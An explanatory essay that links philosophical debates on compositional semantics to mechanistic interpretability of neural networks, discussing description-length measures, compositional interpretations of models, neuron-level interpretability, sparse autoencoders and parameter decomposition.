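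Lappin and Zadrozny's more important answer is that "synonymous" has two senses: having the same ordinary meaning, and being interchangeable in every expression. "7" and "007" are synonymous only in the first sense, because putting them after "2" gives "27" and "2007". Every compositional semantics that preserves the meanings of the longer numerals must therefore give "7" and "007" different meanings. Lappin and Zadrozny give a version of μ that respects the second sense, which Fregean values also capture. They argue that requiring μ to respect the first sense as well adds a requirement to compositionality. Westerståhl could agree. Both sides accept that the principle excludes very little without this requirement, but they differ over whether it was always part of the principle.

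With the requirement in place, the principle can conflict with evidence. Westerståhl discusses two sentences from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park". They are true in exactly the same circumstances, but if a speaker then says "He whistles", "he" can refer to the walker only after the first sentence. So if meaning is compositional, a sentence's meaning must include more than the circumstances in which it is true. Johan van Benthem had argued that the principle doesn't really constrain anything, because one can choose any meanings for the words and any functions to combine them, and the meanings of all phrases and sentences will follow. Westerståhl replies that speakers already know what many of those phrases and sentences mean, so the meanings that follow may be wrong.

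Others constrain the combining functions. Zadrozny proposes limiting them to a definite class, such as polynomials, which only add and multiply, and proves that no polynomial works for numerals that grow on the left. In fact, no function of any kind works. In another of Zadrozny's examples, someone wants "a or (b and c)" to mean what "(a or b) and c" ordinarily means. The tables make this possible, but not if the meanings have to be truth-values. Suppose a is true and b is false. Then "b and c" is false whatever c is, while "(a or b) and c" is true exactly when c is true, so the truth-values of a and "b and c" don't determine the truth-value of the whole.

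Linguists often restrict the combining functions further. The philosopher David Lewis favoured a single rule for every language, in which one part means a function and the other parts supply its inputs. For example, "conquered Gaul" might mean a function that returns true for Caesar and false for Cicero. Many textbooks allow a few more rules but treat each one as a drawback. A rule shared by all languages also excludes a case that the ordinary definitions allow. Zoltán Szabó imagined Crypto-English, which is like English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have swapped meanings, along with any synonyms they have. The same sentences are synonymous in both languages, so if English passes the substitution test, Crypto-English does too. Crypto-English is ruled out only if both languages must combine the same word meanings in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia,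 citing Josh Dever, concludes that compositionality constrains a theory only together with independent constraints on the syntax, the meanings of words and the meanings of complex expressions.

### A useful extra parameter

Changing the meanings is not always cheating. For numerals that grow on the left, let the meaning of a numeral be a pair (n, p), where n is the number it stands for and p is the value of the next place to the left. Then "7" means (7, 10) and "007" means (7, 1000). Putting a digit d in front gives

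(d × p + n, 10 × p)

For d = 2, the rule correctly turns (7, 10) into (27, 100) and (7, 1000) into (2007, 10000). It even satisfies Zadrozny's restriction, because it only adds and multiplies.

But n and p together determine the numeral, so no two numerals have the same meaning, just as with Westerståhl's pairs. Werning's requirement would therefore reject these meanings along with the trivial cases. That seems wrong, because the pair captures a real fact about our notation, that what a digit contributes depends on how many digits follow it. One short rule also covers every numeral, without the separate entry for each that a table would need.

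Baltag and colleagues defend such repairs with a remark by Samson Abramsky. Adding parameters could in theory make the principle trivial, but in practice finding the right one usually represents "some genuine insight into the structure at hand". The memory states that gave "x+1" a meaning were such a parameter, as were Carnap's possible situations. Groenendijk and Stokhof handled the whistling man similarly, by adding to a sentence's meaning what later pronouns can refer to. Westerståhl observes that nobody would have arrived at that semantics from a general proof that some compositional semantics exists.

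### Counting the cost of exceptions

The place-value rule differs from the table mainly in length, and Zadrozny later made length part of the definition. Under this proposal, a compositional semantics is the shortest encoding of the meanings that satisfies the homomorphism equation, covering as much of the language as possible. The worked example has ten verbs and a hundred nouns, which form 1,000 two-word sentences. All have regular meanings except "kick bucket", which means "die". Listing the sentences with their meanings takes 18,000 symbols, at 18 per sentence. Grouping the verbs and nouns into classes and writing rules for the classes takes fewer than 300 symbols, including a separate rule for the idiom. An exception therefore makes the description longer without making the whole language non-compositional. With a thousand exceptions, the rules would be little shorter than the list.

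Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn this idea into a score for the internal states of networks and brains. Let Z be a collection of vectors, such as the activations of one layer on many images. Nobody has divided these vectors into parts, so the definition looks for a code in which a short "sentence" of discrete symbols describes each vector. Call the sentences W, and let f be the function that turns a sentence into a vector. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, and K(x|y) is the length when the program receives y as an input. The score is

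C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The researchers assume that the shortest program for a compositional representation first writes the sentences and then translates them into vectors. The numerator is then the sum of four lengths:

- K(p), the description of the code itself, including how often each sentence occurs;
- K(W|p), the bits needed to say which sentence belongs to each vector;
- K(f), the description of the function from sentences to vectors;
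- K(Z|W, f), the bits needed to correct the errors that f makes.

The denominator contains only the last two. The score is high when the vectors vary a lot but a short, accurate function still produces them from their sentences. The code, the sentences and the function must be the ones that make the total shortest, so a researcher can't choose them to suit a favourite interpretation.

Suppose a layer represents objects by colour, shape and size, each with ten possible values, which gives 1,000 kinds of object. Each sentence has three symbols, all drawn from the same vocabulary of ten. We have collected 10,000 vectors of 240 bits each, with all kinds of object equally common. Specifying which of the 1,000 sentences belongs to a vector takes about 10 bits, so the whole collection takes about 100,000 bits. For simplicity, we ignore the description of the code and assume that f makes no errors.

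In one layer, each symbol contributes its own block of 80 bits, and f puts the three blocks side by side. Describing f takes a table of ten blocks, or 800 bits, plus a short instruction to join them, which we can also ignore. In another layer, the 1,000 vectors have nothing in common, so describing f means listing them all, which takes 240,000 bits.

| | Rule | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Entries to store | 10 | 1,000 |
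| Length of f, in bits | 800 | 240,000 |
| Length of the sentences, in bits | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Score | 100,800 / 800 = 126 | 340,000 / 240,000 ≈ 1.4 |

With sentences of four symbols, the rule would still need ten entries, but the table would need 10,000. The table also doesn't use the three positions, and a single symbol for each kind of object would work just as well. The table is the crudest device again, since it treats every whole as its own part, and here it gets a low score.

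The scores depend on how many vectors we collect, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. If we collect 100,000 vectors instead of 10,000, the sentences grow tenfold while both functions stay the same, and the scores rise to about 1,251 and 5.2.

### Estimating the score

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice researchers can only estimate the score. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated C(Z) for artificial representations generated by programs they had written. The score rose with sentence length. It fell when groups of neighbouring words had to be looked up together, as with idioms, and when the grammar had more rules. A common alternative measure, which checks whether similar sentences have similar vectors, fell as sentences grew longer and was highest for a vocabulary of one word.

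For other systems they used a version in which the sentences are given in advance. They trained a neural network to predict each meaning from its sentence, one example after another, and added up the bits needed to correct its predictions. A simple mapping gives a low total because the network learns it quickly. They applied this method to signals that artificial agents had invented to describe objects to each other. Ordinary training produced a language with a score of 1, the lowest possible, which means that knowing the sentences saved no bits. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the agents and taught them the previous generation's language.

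English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese received similar scores, but this is weak evidence about the languages themselves. The sentences were English image captions and machine translations of them, the "meanings" were vectors from another trained model, and the researchers assumed that all five languages were equally expressive.

They did not estimate C(Z) for any trained network, which would also require discovering the sentences. They suggest training a further network to find them, but warn that the result may depend on its design, its training settings and the amount of data. The choice of programming language also matters for small collections. Switching languages changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible only when the collection is large enough. For example, a language with the 1,000-entry table built in could print it with a very short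 program. The definition also assumes discrete parts, so a layer that encodes brightness on a smooth scale scores poorly even if the encoding is very simple.

Limits on complexity matter for networks too, because Sutter and colleagues have proved a matching triviality result about interpretations of networks. But a short description of a layer's activations describes only the activations. Later layers may not use the parts it identifies, and C(Z) would be the same either way.

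## What would a compositional interpretation of a trained network be?

A semantics for a trained network has to cover both what the components compute and the activations that pass between them. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), proposed one that applies to many kinds of AI models. It is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), added a test of whether an explanation is accurate and a measure of its length.

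### Wiring diagrams

In both accounts, the syntax of a model is a string diagram, in which boxes represent processes and wires carry values between them. Two boxes can be connected in sequence, so that the output of one is the input of the next, or placed in parallel, so that neither affects the other. A wire can fork, which copies its value, or end, which discards it. Only the connections matter, so bending a wire or sliding a box along it does not change the diagram.

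A diagram alone computes nothing. The semantics gives each wire a set of possible values and each box a function from its inputs to its outputs. (Tull and colleagues also allow random processes and the operations of a quantum computer.) Let m(f) be the function that box f computes. Boxes that stand end to end combine by composition, as commands joined by a semicolon do. Boxes that stand side by side act separately:

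m(f beside g)(x, y) = (m(f)(x), m(g)(y))

Both rules are instances of the homomorphism equation. A compositional model consists of a diagram, a collection of functions, and a map m that satisfies these rules. Category theorists call such a structure-preserving map a functor.

Suppose a linear model predicts the price of a flat as 2,000 times the floor area in square metres, plus 10,000 times the number of rooms, plus 50,000. In its diagram, one box multiplies the area by 2,000, another beside it multiplies the number of rooms by 10,000, a third supplies the constant, and a last box adds the results. For 80 square metres and three rooms, the wires into the last box carry 160,000, 30,000 and 50,000, and the output is 240,000.

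A decision tree needs more wiring. Tull and colleagues adapt one that predicts bicycle rentals. It first tests whether at most 400 days have passed since the start of 2011. If so, it tests whether at most 100 have passed; if not, it tests whether the temperature is at least 11 degrees. Each of the four routes ends in a prediction. In the diagram, each test is a box that outputs a "yes" wire and a "no" wire. Both wires carry a copy of the input and a marker that is true on the route the input follows and false elsewhere. A box at the end of each route outputs that route's prediction if the marker is true and 0 if it is false, and the last box adds the four results. On a warm day in the summer of 2012, the sum might be 0 + 0 + 6,000 + 0.

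### Names for wires and boxes

Researchers usually list linear models and decision trees as "intrinsically interpretable" without defining the phrase. Tull and colleagues define an interpretation as a mapping from a model to terms that people understand. It has two parts. The abstract interpretation names the wires and boxes, and the concrete interpretation gives meanings to the values and functions in the semantics. For example, a wire might be named "brightness", with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. The two parts must agree wherever both apply, and either may have gaps. The interpretations of the flat-price model and the rental tree have no gaps, because every wire carries something with a name and a phrase such as "price per square metre" can describe what each box does.

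A neural network also has a string diagram. Each neuron is a linear model followed by a simple fixed function, so the boxes are about as plain as those of the flat-price model. However, the wires in the middle have no names. People know what the inputs and outputs stand for because they chose the training data, but training determined everything in between. Tull and colleagues conclude that explicit structure makes an interpretation possible but does not supply one.

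Under Tull and colleagues' definition, a rule-based model with a million rules is, oddly, fully interpretable as long as each rule makes sense, even if nobody could trace a decision without software. Most researchers call rule-based models interpretable only when they are small, but Tull and colleagues treat size as a separate matter.

Named wiring supports some conclusions that no amount of input-output testing could establish. If no path of wires leads from an input to an output, the input cannot affect that output, whatever functions are in the boxes. This argument rarely applies to an ordinary network, where almost every input has a path to every output. Named wiring also lets us swap one box for another and work out what changes.

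### Two labellings that must agree

Gauderis and colleagues apply these definitions to networks that someone has already trained, where researchers still have to find the names. Let s(f) be the label that box f receives as a piece of the structure, and let b(g) be the label that a function g receives for its behaviour. A compositional interpretation requires, for every box with a label,

s(f) = b(m(f))

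There are again two routes to one destination. One can label the box directly, or find the function it computes and label that.

Labels that describe only behaviour leave out how a model works. The two synonymous programs that turn n into 2(n+1) would receive the same label although their steps differ. Labels based only on structure may not reflect what a component does. A researcher might label a box "colour" because it lies on the way to the colour output, even though it passes on only the animal's size. Two components that compute the same function might also receive different labels because one is in the third layer and the other in the ninth.

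Ruling out that last case is a strict requirement, because a box that doubles a brightness and a box that doubles a length compute the same function and so, by the equation above, must share a label. Tull and colleagues avoid this by letting the concrete interpretation depend on the wire as well as the value, so that 0.5 can be a degree of brightness on one wire and a size on another. The definition in Gauderis and colleagues has no such extra input, so a box can be labelled "doubles the brightness" only if the semantics already distinguishes brightnesses from lengths.

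### Rebuilding a component from its label

Agreement is cheap if the labels are vague. Every box in a network computes a mathematical function, so the label "a mathematical function" fits them all and satisfies the equation. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, compositional faithfulness: someone who has only the label must be able to reconstruct what the component does. Let r(l) be the function that a reader reconstructs from the label l, and let d measure the distance between two functions. An interpretation is compositionally faithful, up to a tolerance ε, if for every box f that it explains

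d(m(f), r(s(f))) ≤ ε

The requirement builds on a distinction from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Gauderis and colleagues match boxes instead of layers, because one computation may span several layers or occupy only part of one.

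The Fregean value of the bracket-counting component could not distinguish "counts brackets" from "tracks whether the number is odd". Compositional faithfulness can, because it compares the component's own output with the reconstruction. When the component outputs 7, a reader with the first label reconstructs 7 and a reader with the second reconstructs 1. The drawback is that the semantics is not fully abstract, meaning that components that could replace each other in this network without changing any of its outputs may still need different labels.

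The definition of the distance d must also specify which inputs it is measured on. If the component counts correctly up to 20 and then stays at 20, the interpretation "counts brackets" is almost exact on ordinary text but badly wrong on some long computer programs. Gauderis and colleagues leave this choice to the reader, who can measure the distance on natural inputs or, more strictly, on runs in which someone has altered the network's internal states.

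They also hold that reconstructing every component recovers the behaviour of the whole. This follows from compositionality if the tolerance is zero, but it can fail with a positive tolerance because later components may magnify earlier errors. For example, if the reconstruction of one component is off by 0.01 and the next component multiplies its input by 500, the result is off by 5. Long chains of components therefore need tighter tolerances or a separate check on the final output.

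### What an explanation costs

Many faithful interpretations may fit one network, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They use the minimum description length principle, which scores a theory by the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to correct its errors. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) had already applied the principle to a network's activations, choosing the shortest description whose error stayed below a set limit. Gauderis and colleagues choose among explanations of the network's computation in the same way. They can set the limit on errors in advance because an interpreter, unlike a scientist with noisy data, can calculate exactly what the network does.

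Nobody has a good way to measure the length of an explanation in human terms, so the sum of two quantities serves as a substitute. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the function in each box. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to state how those functions correspond to human concepts, and it varies from reader to reader. The sum is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, because anyone who has the parts, the wiring and the labelling method can work the explanation out. Lowering this limit guarantees that an explanation of at most that length exists, but not that the shortest explanation gets shorter.

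Changing the diagram can lower the representation cost. A syntactic refinement replaces the diagram with another that has the same overall function, typically by splitting a box into several smaller ones. The refinement is compressive if the representation cost does not rise. Gauderis and colleagues allow much the same freedom to change the syntax as Janssen's theorem did, but each new box and wire adds to the representation cost.

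A cheaper diagram may still contain boxes that are harder to understand. By the parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement improves the explanation exactly when

fall in representation cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost

This only rearranges the condition that the sum of the two costs should not increase. The difficult part is measuring the right-hand side.

### Ten animals in ten colours

Suppose a model names ten kinds of animal in ten colours. Its earlier layers reduce each picture to a shape code and a pigment code, with ten possible values each. One diagram of the remaining step has a single box containing a 100-entry table, which gives an answer such as "red fox" for each pair of codes. Another diagram has two separate ten-entry tables, one that turns shape codes into animals and one that turns pigment codes into colours.

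In one of their examples, Gauderis and colleagues count 16 bits for each box or wire, and we can use the same figure here. Both diagrams have two input wires and two output wires. Picking one of ten names takes 4 bits, so each entry in the large table takes 8 bits and each entry in a small table takes 4.

| | One table | Two tables |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and wires | 5 | 6 |
| Cost of the wiring, in bits | 80 | 96 |
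| Table entries | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of the entries, in bits | 800 | 80 |
| Representation cost, in bits | 880 | 176 |

The refinement saves 704 bits. Suppose that explaining the large table to some reader takes 150 bits and explaining the two small ones takes 250. The explanation then takes 100 more bits, which is less than the saving, so the criterion accepts the two tables. It would reject them only if they took over 704 more bits to explain than the large one. The new diagram also shows that the shape code cannot affect the colour answer, because no wire connects them.

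Real models have exceptions. If this one treats white foxes as white wolves, the two tables give the wrong prediction for one pair of codes in 100. A reader with a tolerance of 2% can ignore that. A reader who wants exact agreement must list the exception, which takes 8 bits for the pair of codes and 8 for the answer. Ignoring the extra wiring, the two tables and their list of exceptions take fewer bits than the large table until there are 44 exceptions.

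Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 64 input features, two animals and two colours, using 8 bits for each weight. As a single box, it takes 2,096 bits. A diagram with separate outputs for animal and colour, in which the colour output still receives a signal from the animal pathway, takes 1,824. Removing that connection saves eight weights and one wire, or 80 bits, leaving 1,744. Removing it is valid because, in their example, the trained model keeps the two computations separate even though the first diagram connects them.

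Neither calculation shows that a network gets its answers this way. The large table and the two small ones compute the same function, so a network that had memorised a hundred separate answers would allow the same refinement. The explanation would then give the right outputs but misdescribe how the network produces them. Compositional faithfulness does not rule this out, because it compares the functions that boxes compute, not the steps inside them. Researchers could start from a finer diagram, with a box for every neuron, and require each box to match its replacement. But as Gauderis and colleagues point out, this hides any regularity spread over several components. Requiring only the whole network to match can reveal such regularities, but the original components may no longer correspond to anything in the new diagram.

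### Short descriptions that are hard to read

So far the framework is theoretical. Gauderis and colleagues prove statements about costs and calculate the costs for the toy classifier, but they do not refine a trained network or measure how hard people find an explanation. They address how to divide a model into parts, and leave describing the parts and checking the descriptions to other work. They suggest automating the search for refinements with tensor networks, which represent a large computation as a product of many small arrays.

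In practice, researchers can lower the representation cost but can only hope that the interpretation cost does not rise by more. Gauderis and colleagues expect the two to fall together, because the regularities that a model exploits in a task are often the concepts that people use to understand it. They cite Ayonrinde and Jaburi's weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, within some class of complexity. The class has no definition yet, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for the conjecture. They use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model depends on and no human could grasp, and concede that interpretability research may be fundamentally flawed if such concepts are important to what models do.

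Tull and colleagues report the objection that there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only to do well at one task to learn the concepts that people would use. A compression may also capture the wrong regularities. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares Johannes Kepler, who condensed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but the stenographer has found patterns in the notation and learned nothing about the planets. The paper also discusses the Sheffer stroke, a sign for "not both" that can replace "and", "or", "not" and two other logical signs. A logic with one sign instead of five has fewer parts to describe, but its formulas can be longer, such as "(p|p)|(q|q)" for "p or q".

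Gauderis and colleagues accept that a refinement can shorten the description while making the parts harder to read. Because the length of a description depends on the code, they suggest choosing a code that reserves short descriptions for features that tend to help readers, such as few connections, few dimensions or a clear hierarchy. If a shorter description is never harder to interpret under the chosen code, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion, because it doesn't make interpretation harder. But confirming that a code has this property requires already knowing how hard the representations are to interpret. They acknowledge that the code in their worked example lacks this property.

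They also reply that none of their theorems assumes the conjecture. With a suitable code, if humans could not understand a model any better, it would have no successful compressive refinement, and that failure would be informative. Sceptics can treat the code as expressing a hope rather than a belief, and if the hope is misplaced, the code is only less efficient than it could have been. This defends the theorems, but the advice to minimise representation cost still needs something like the conjecture. A failed search is also ambiguous, because it may have missed a good refinement.

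Opening boxes also adds wiring, and a diagram of a trillion simple boxes would be too large to be useful. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Danhofer and colleagues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from simpler functions of a few variables each, and that the number of these pieces grows only as a fixed power of the input size. This makes a manageable diagram more plausible than it would be with exponential growth. But the number of pieces can still be enormous, and the result does not imply that training finds a compact arrangement.

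Description length also assumes a reader who can work out everything a short description implies. The program for a random number generator may be only a few lines long, but nobody can tell its millionth output just by reading them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and Gauderis and colleagues suggest that this measure models human readers better.

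Results from trained models give some reason for optimism. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. They found the pieces highly interpretable, and changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one piece. But they regard a short description of the weights as only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

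## Which parts of a network can carry a meaning?

The definition of a compositional interpretation applies to any way of dividing a network into boxes, so researchers still have to choose one. Gauderis and colleagues warn that even perfect descriptions of badly chosen parts will not explain the whole. A good part should have one describable role wherever it is active, and the roles of all the parts should add up to the model's behaviour.

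### Neurons and superposition

Each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each of these neurons multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In many recent models the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation reverses the direction of the added vector, so researchers often describe the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

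For years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts of a network to assign meanings to, even though they look like natural units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. In the standard example, a single neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

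The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons stores the features as overlapping patterns. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction, with equal angles between them:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the matching entries of the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with 0. If only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). The totals for A, B and C are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the readings are correctly 0, 1 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together, and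 many features of text are rare.

In this example, neither neuron has a single role. The first takes part in all three features, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Each direction does have a single role, so if networks work this way, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions can far exceed the number of dimensions.

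### The return to neurons

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. Some of it came from Cammarata and Chris Olah, who in 2019 found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also found that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

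Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's, even though both versions had the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than for the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would suggest.

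Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the open language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

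Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role extends to new inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains why the inputs share a neuron, but a description of the trained neuron still has to mention both "iy" and "do it yourself". Each extension makes the description longer but not useless, as with the idioms in Zadrozny's calculation.

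Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

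They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Moving the outputs supplies some of the extra contexts that a component lacks when it occurs in only one place. The result also suggests that the layers of one model encode information similarly enough for such moves to make sense.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

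*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested whether a neuron's description is good enough to stand in for the neuron. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a judge model then used the descriptions to make predictions.

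The judge was 95% accurate at telling whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. The test resembles compositional faithfulness and has the same weakness, because small errors could build up if thousands of simulated neurons ran together.

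Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the others, but some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

Their descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters how much the weak ones contribute. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this result comes from one model, and that the test did not alter an MLP block that is active on every token. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The share of neurons needed for each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest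 Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An explanation of one prediction therefore involves more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

Some researchers doubt that the new work changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's estimate does not contradict Cammarata's, because a network can be made of neurons that people can interpret and still be mostly unexplained.

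Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, does expect superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, for example, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, while the four MLPs that write to it have 3,072 neurons each, or 12,288 in total. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons may be good parts for describing what a layer computes, but the information passing between layers still has to be divided into directions.

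### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find such directions. Its list of directions is called a dictionary, and each entry a feature. The input is a vector x of the model's activations, and the dictionary usually has many more features than x has dimensions. For each feature f, the autoencoder computes

a(f) = max(0, x·e(f) + c(f))

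Here e(f) is the direction that the feature detects, c(f) is a number that sets its threshold, and x·e(f) is the sum of products used to read features A, B and C above. Training keeps most of the values a(f) at zero, so the few that remain form a sparse code for x. The autoencoder then rebuilds the input by adding up each feature's output direction d(f), multiplied by a(f), plus a constant vector b:

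x̂ = b + a(1)d(1) + a(2)d(2) + ...

The remainder, x − x̂, is what the dictionary fails to explain. Training tries to make it small while using few features.

Suppose an autoencoder has found the directions A, B and C, uses them for both detection and output, and has all its constants set to zero. Both neurons are active in the input (−1, 1.9), but the code contains only one feature. The sums are −1, 2.15 and −1.15, so the code is (0, 2.15, 0). The reconstruction is 2.15 times B, or about (−1.07, 1.86), which leaves a remainder of about (0.07, 0.04).

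A transcoder uses the same steps to imitate a computation, learning to predict an MLP's output from the activations that enter it. A feature's role is then both what it detects in the input and what it adds to the output. Attention heads need a different design because they move information between tokens. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) uses separate transcoders for the parts of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, that compute where each head should attend. About 10 to 20 of these transcoders' features are active on each token.

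Replacing a computation with its reconstruction can make a model perform much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training compute.

### How many features are there?

The features researchers find also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In the extreme case, every training example would get its own feature, and the dictionary would be another lookup table. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the size of their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. The directions of the new features showed that they were mostly splits of existing ones.

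Patrick Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set of basic units. They found that small dictionaries missed information that larger ones captured, but features from large dictionaries often broke down further. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. We could use the parsimony criterion to choose between such dictionaries only if we could measure how hard each one is to understand.

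A trained dictionary may not give a shorter account than the neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace the circuits responsible for particular behaviours.

Directions may also fail to combine by addition. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. In another experiment, two vectors each steered a model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Neither result should be possible if a direction always meant one concept and its length showed the concept's strength. However, Hewitt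 trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. As with parallel or, how much this matters depends on which contexts a claim about meaning has to cover.

### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025, but each of their components took as much memory as the whole model. A cheaper version that Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published the same year divides each weight matrix, the table of weights that turns one vector into another, into a sum of simple pieces:

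W = u(1)v(1)ᵀ + u(2)v(2)ᵀ + ... + Δ

Each piece has an input direction v and an output direction u. Given an input x, it produces u multiplied by the number v·x. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the input (3, 5) gives (0, 6). The last term, Δ, contains any weights the pieces miss. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find computations that overlap in superposition.

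Almost any matrix can be split into pieces in many ways, so the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any given input. A second network estimates which pieces matter, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output nearly unchanged. Requiring this for every combination is stricter than requiring it only when all the others are removed at once. For example, if one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method counts both as important.

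This requirement also discourages splitting one general piece into several narrow ones. Suppose ten narrow pieces each did the general piece's whole job, but only for one kind of text. The output would be right with only the relevant piece switched on, but wrong if some of the other nine were on too. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

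In the main experiment, 9,972 pieces were in use across the model's 24 matrices, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Some pieces have roles that combine in a readable way. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each available token. One query piece in the second layer is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key piece is active on "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is".

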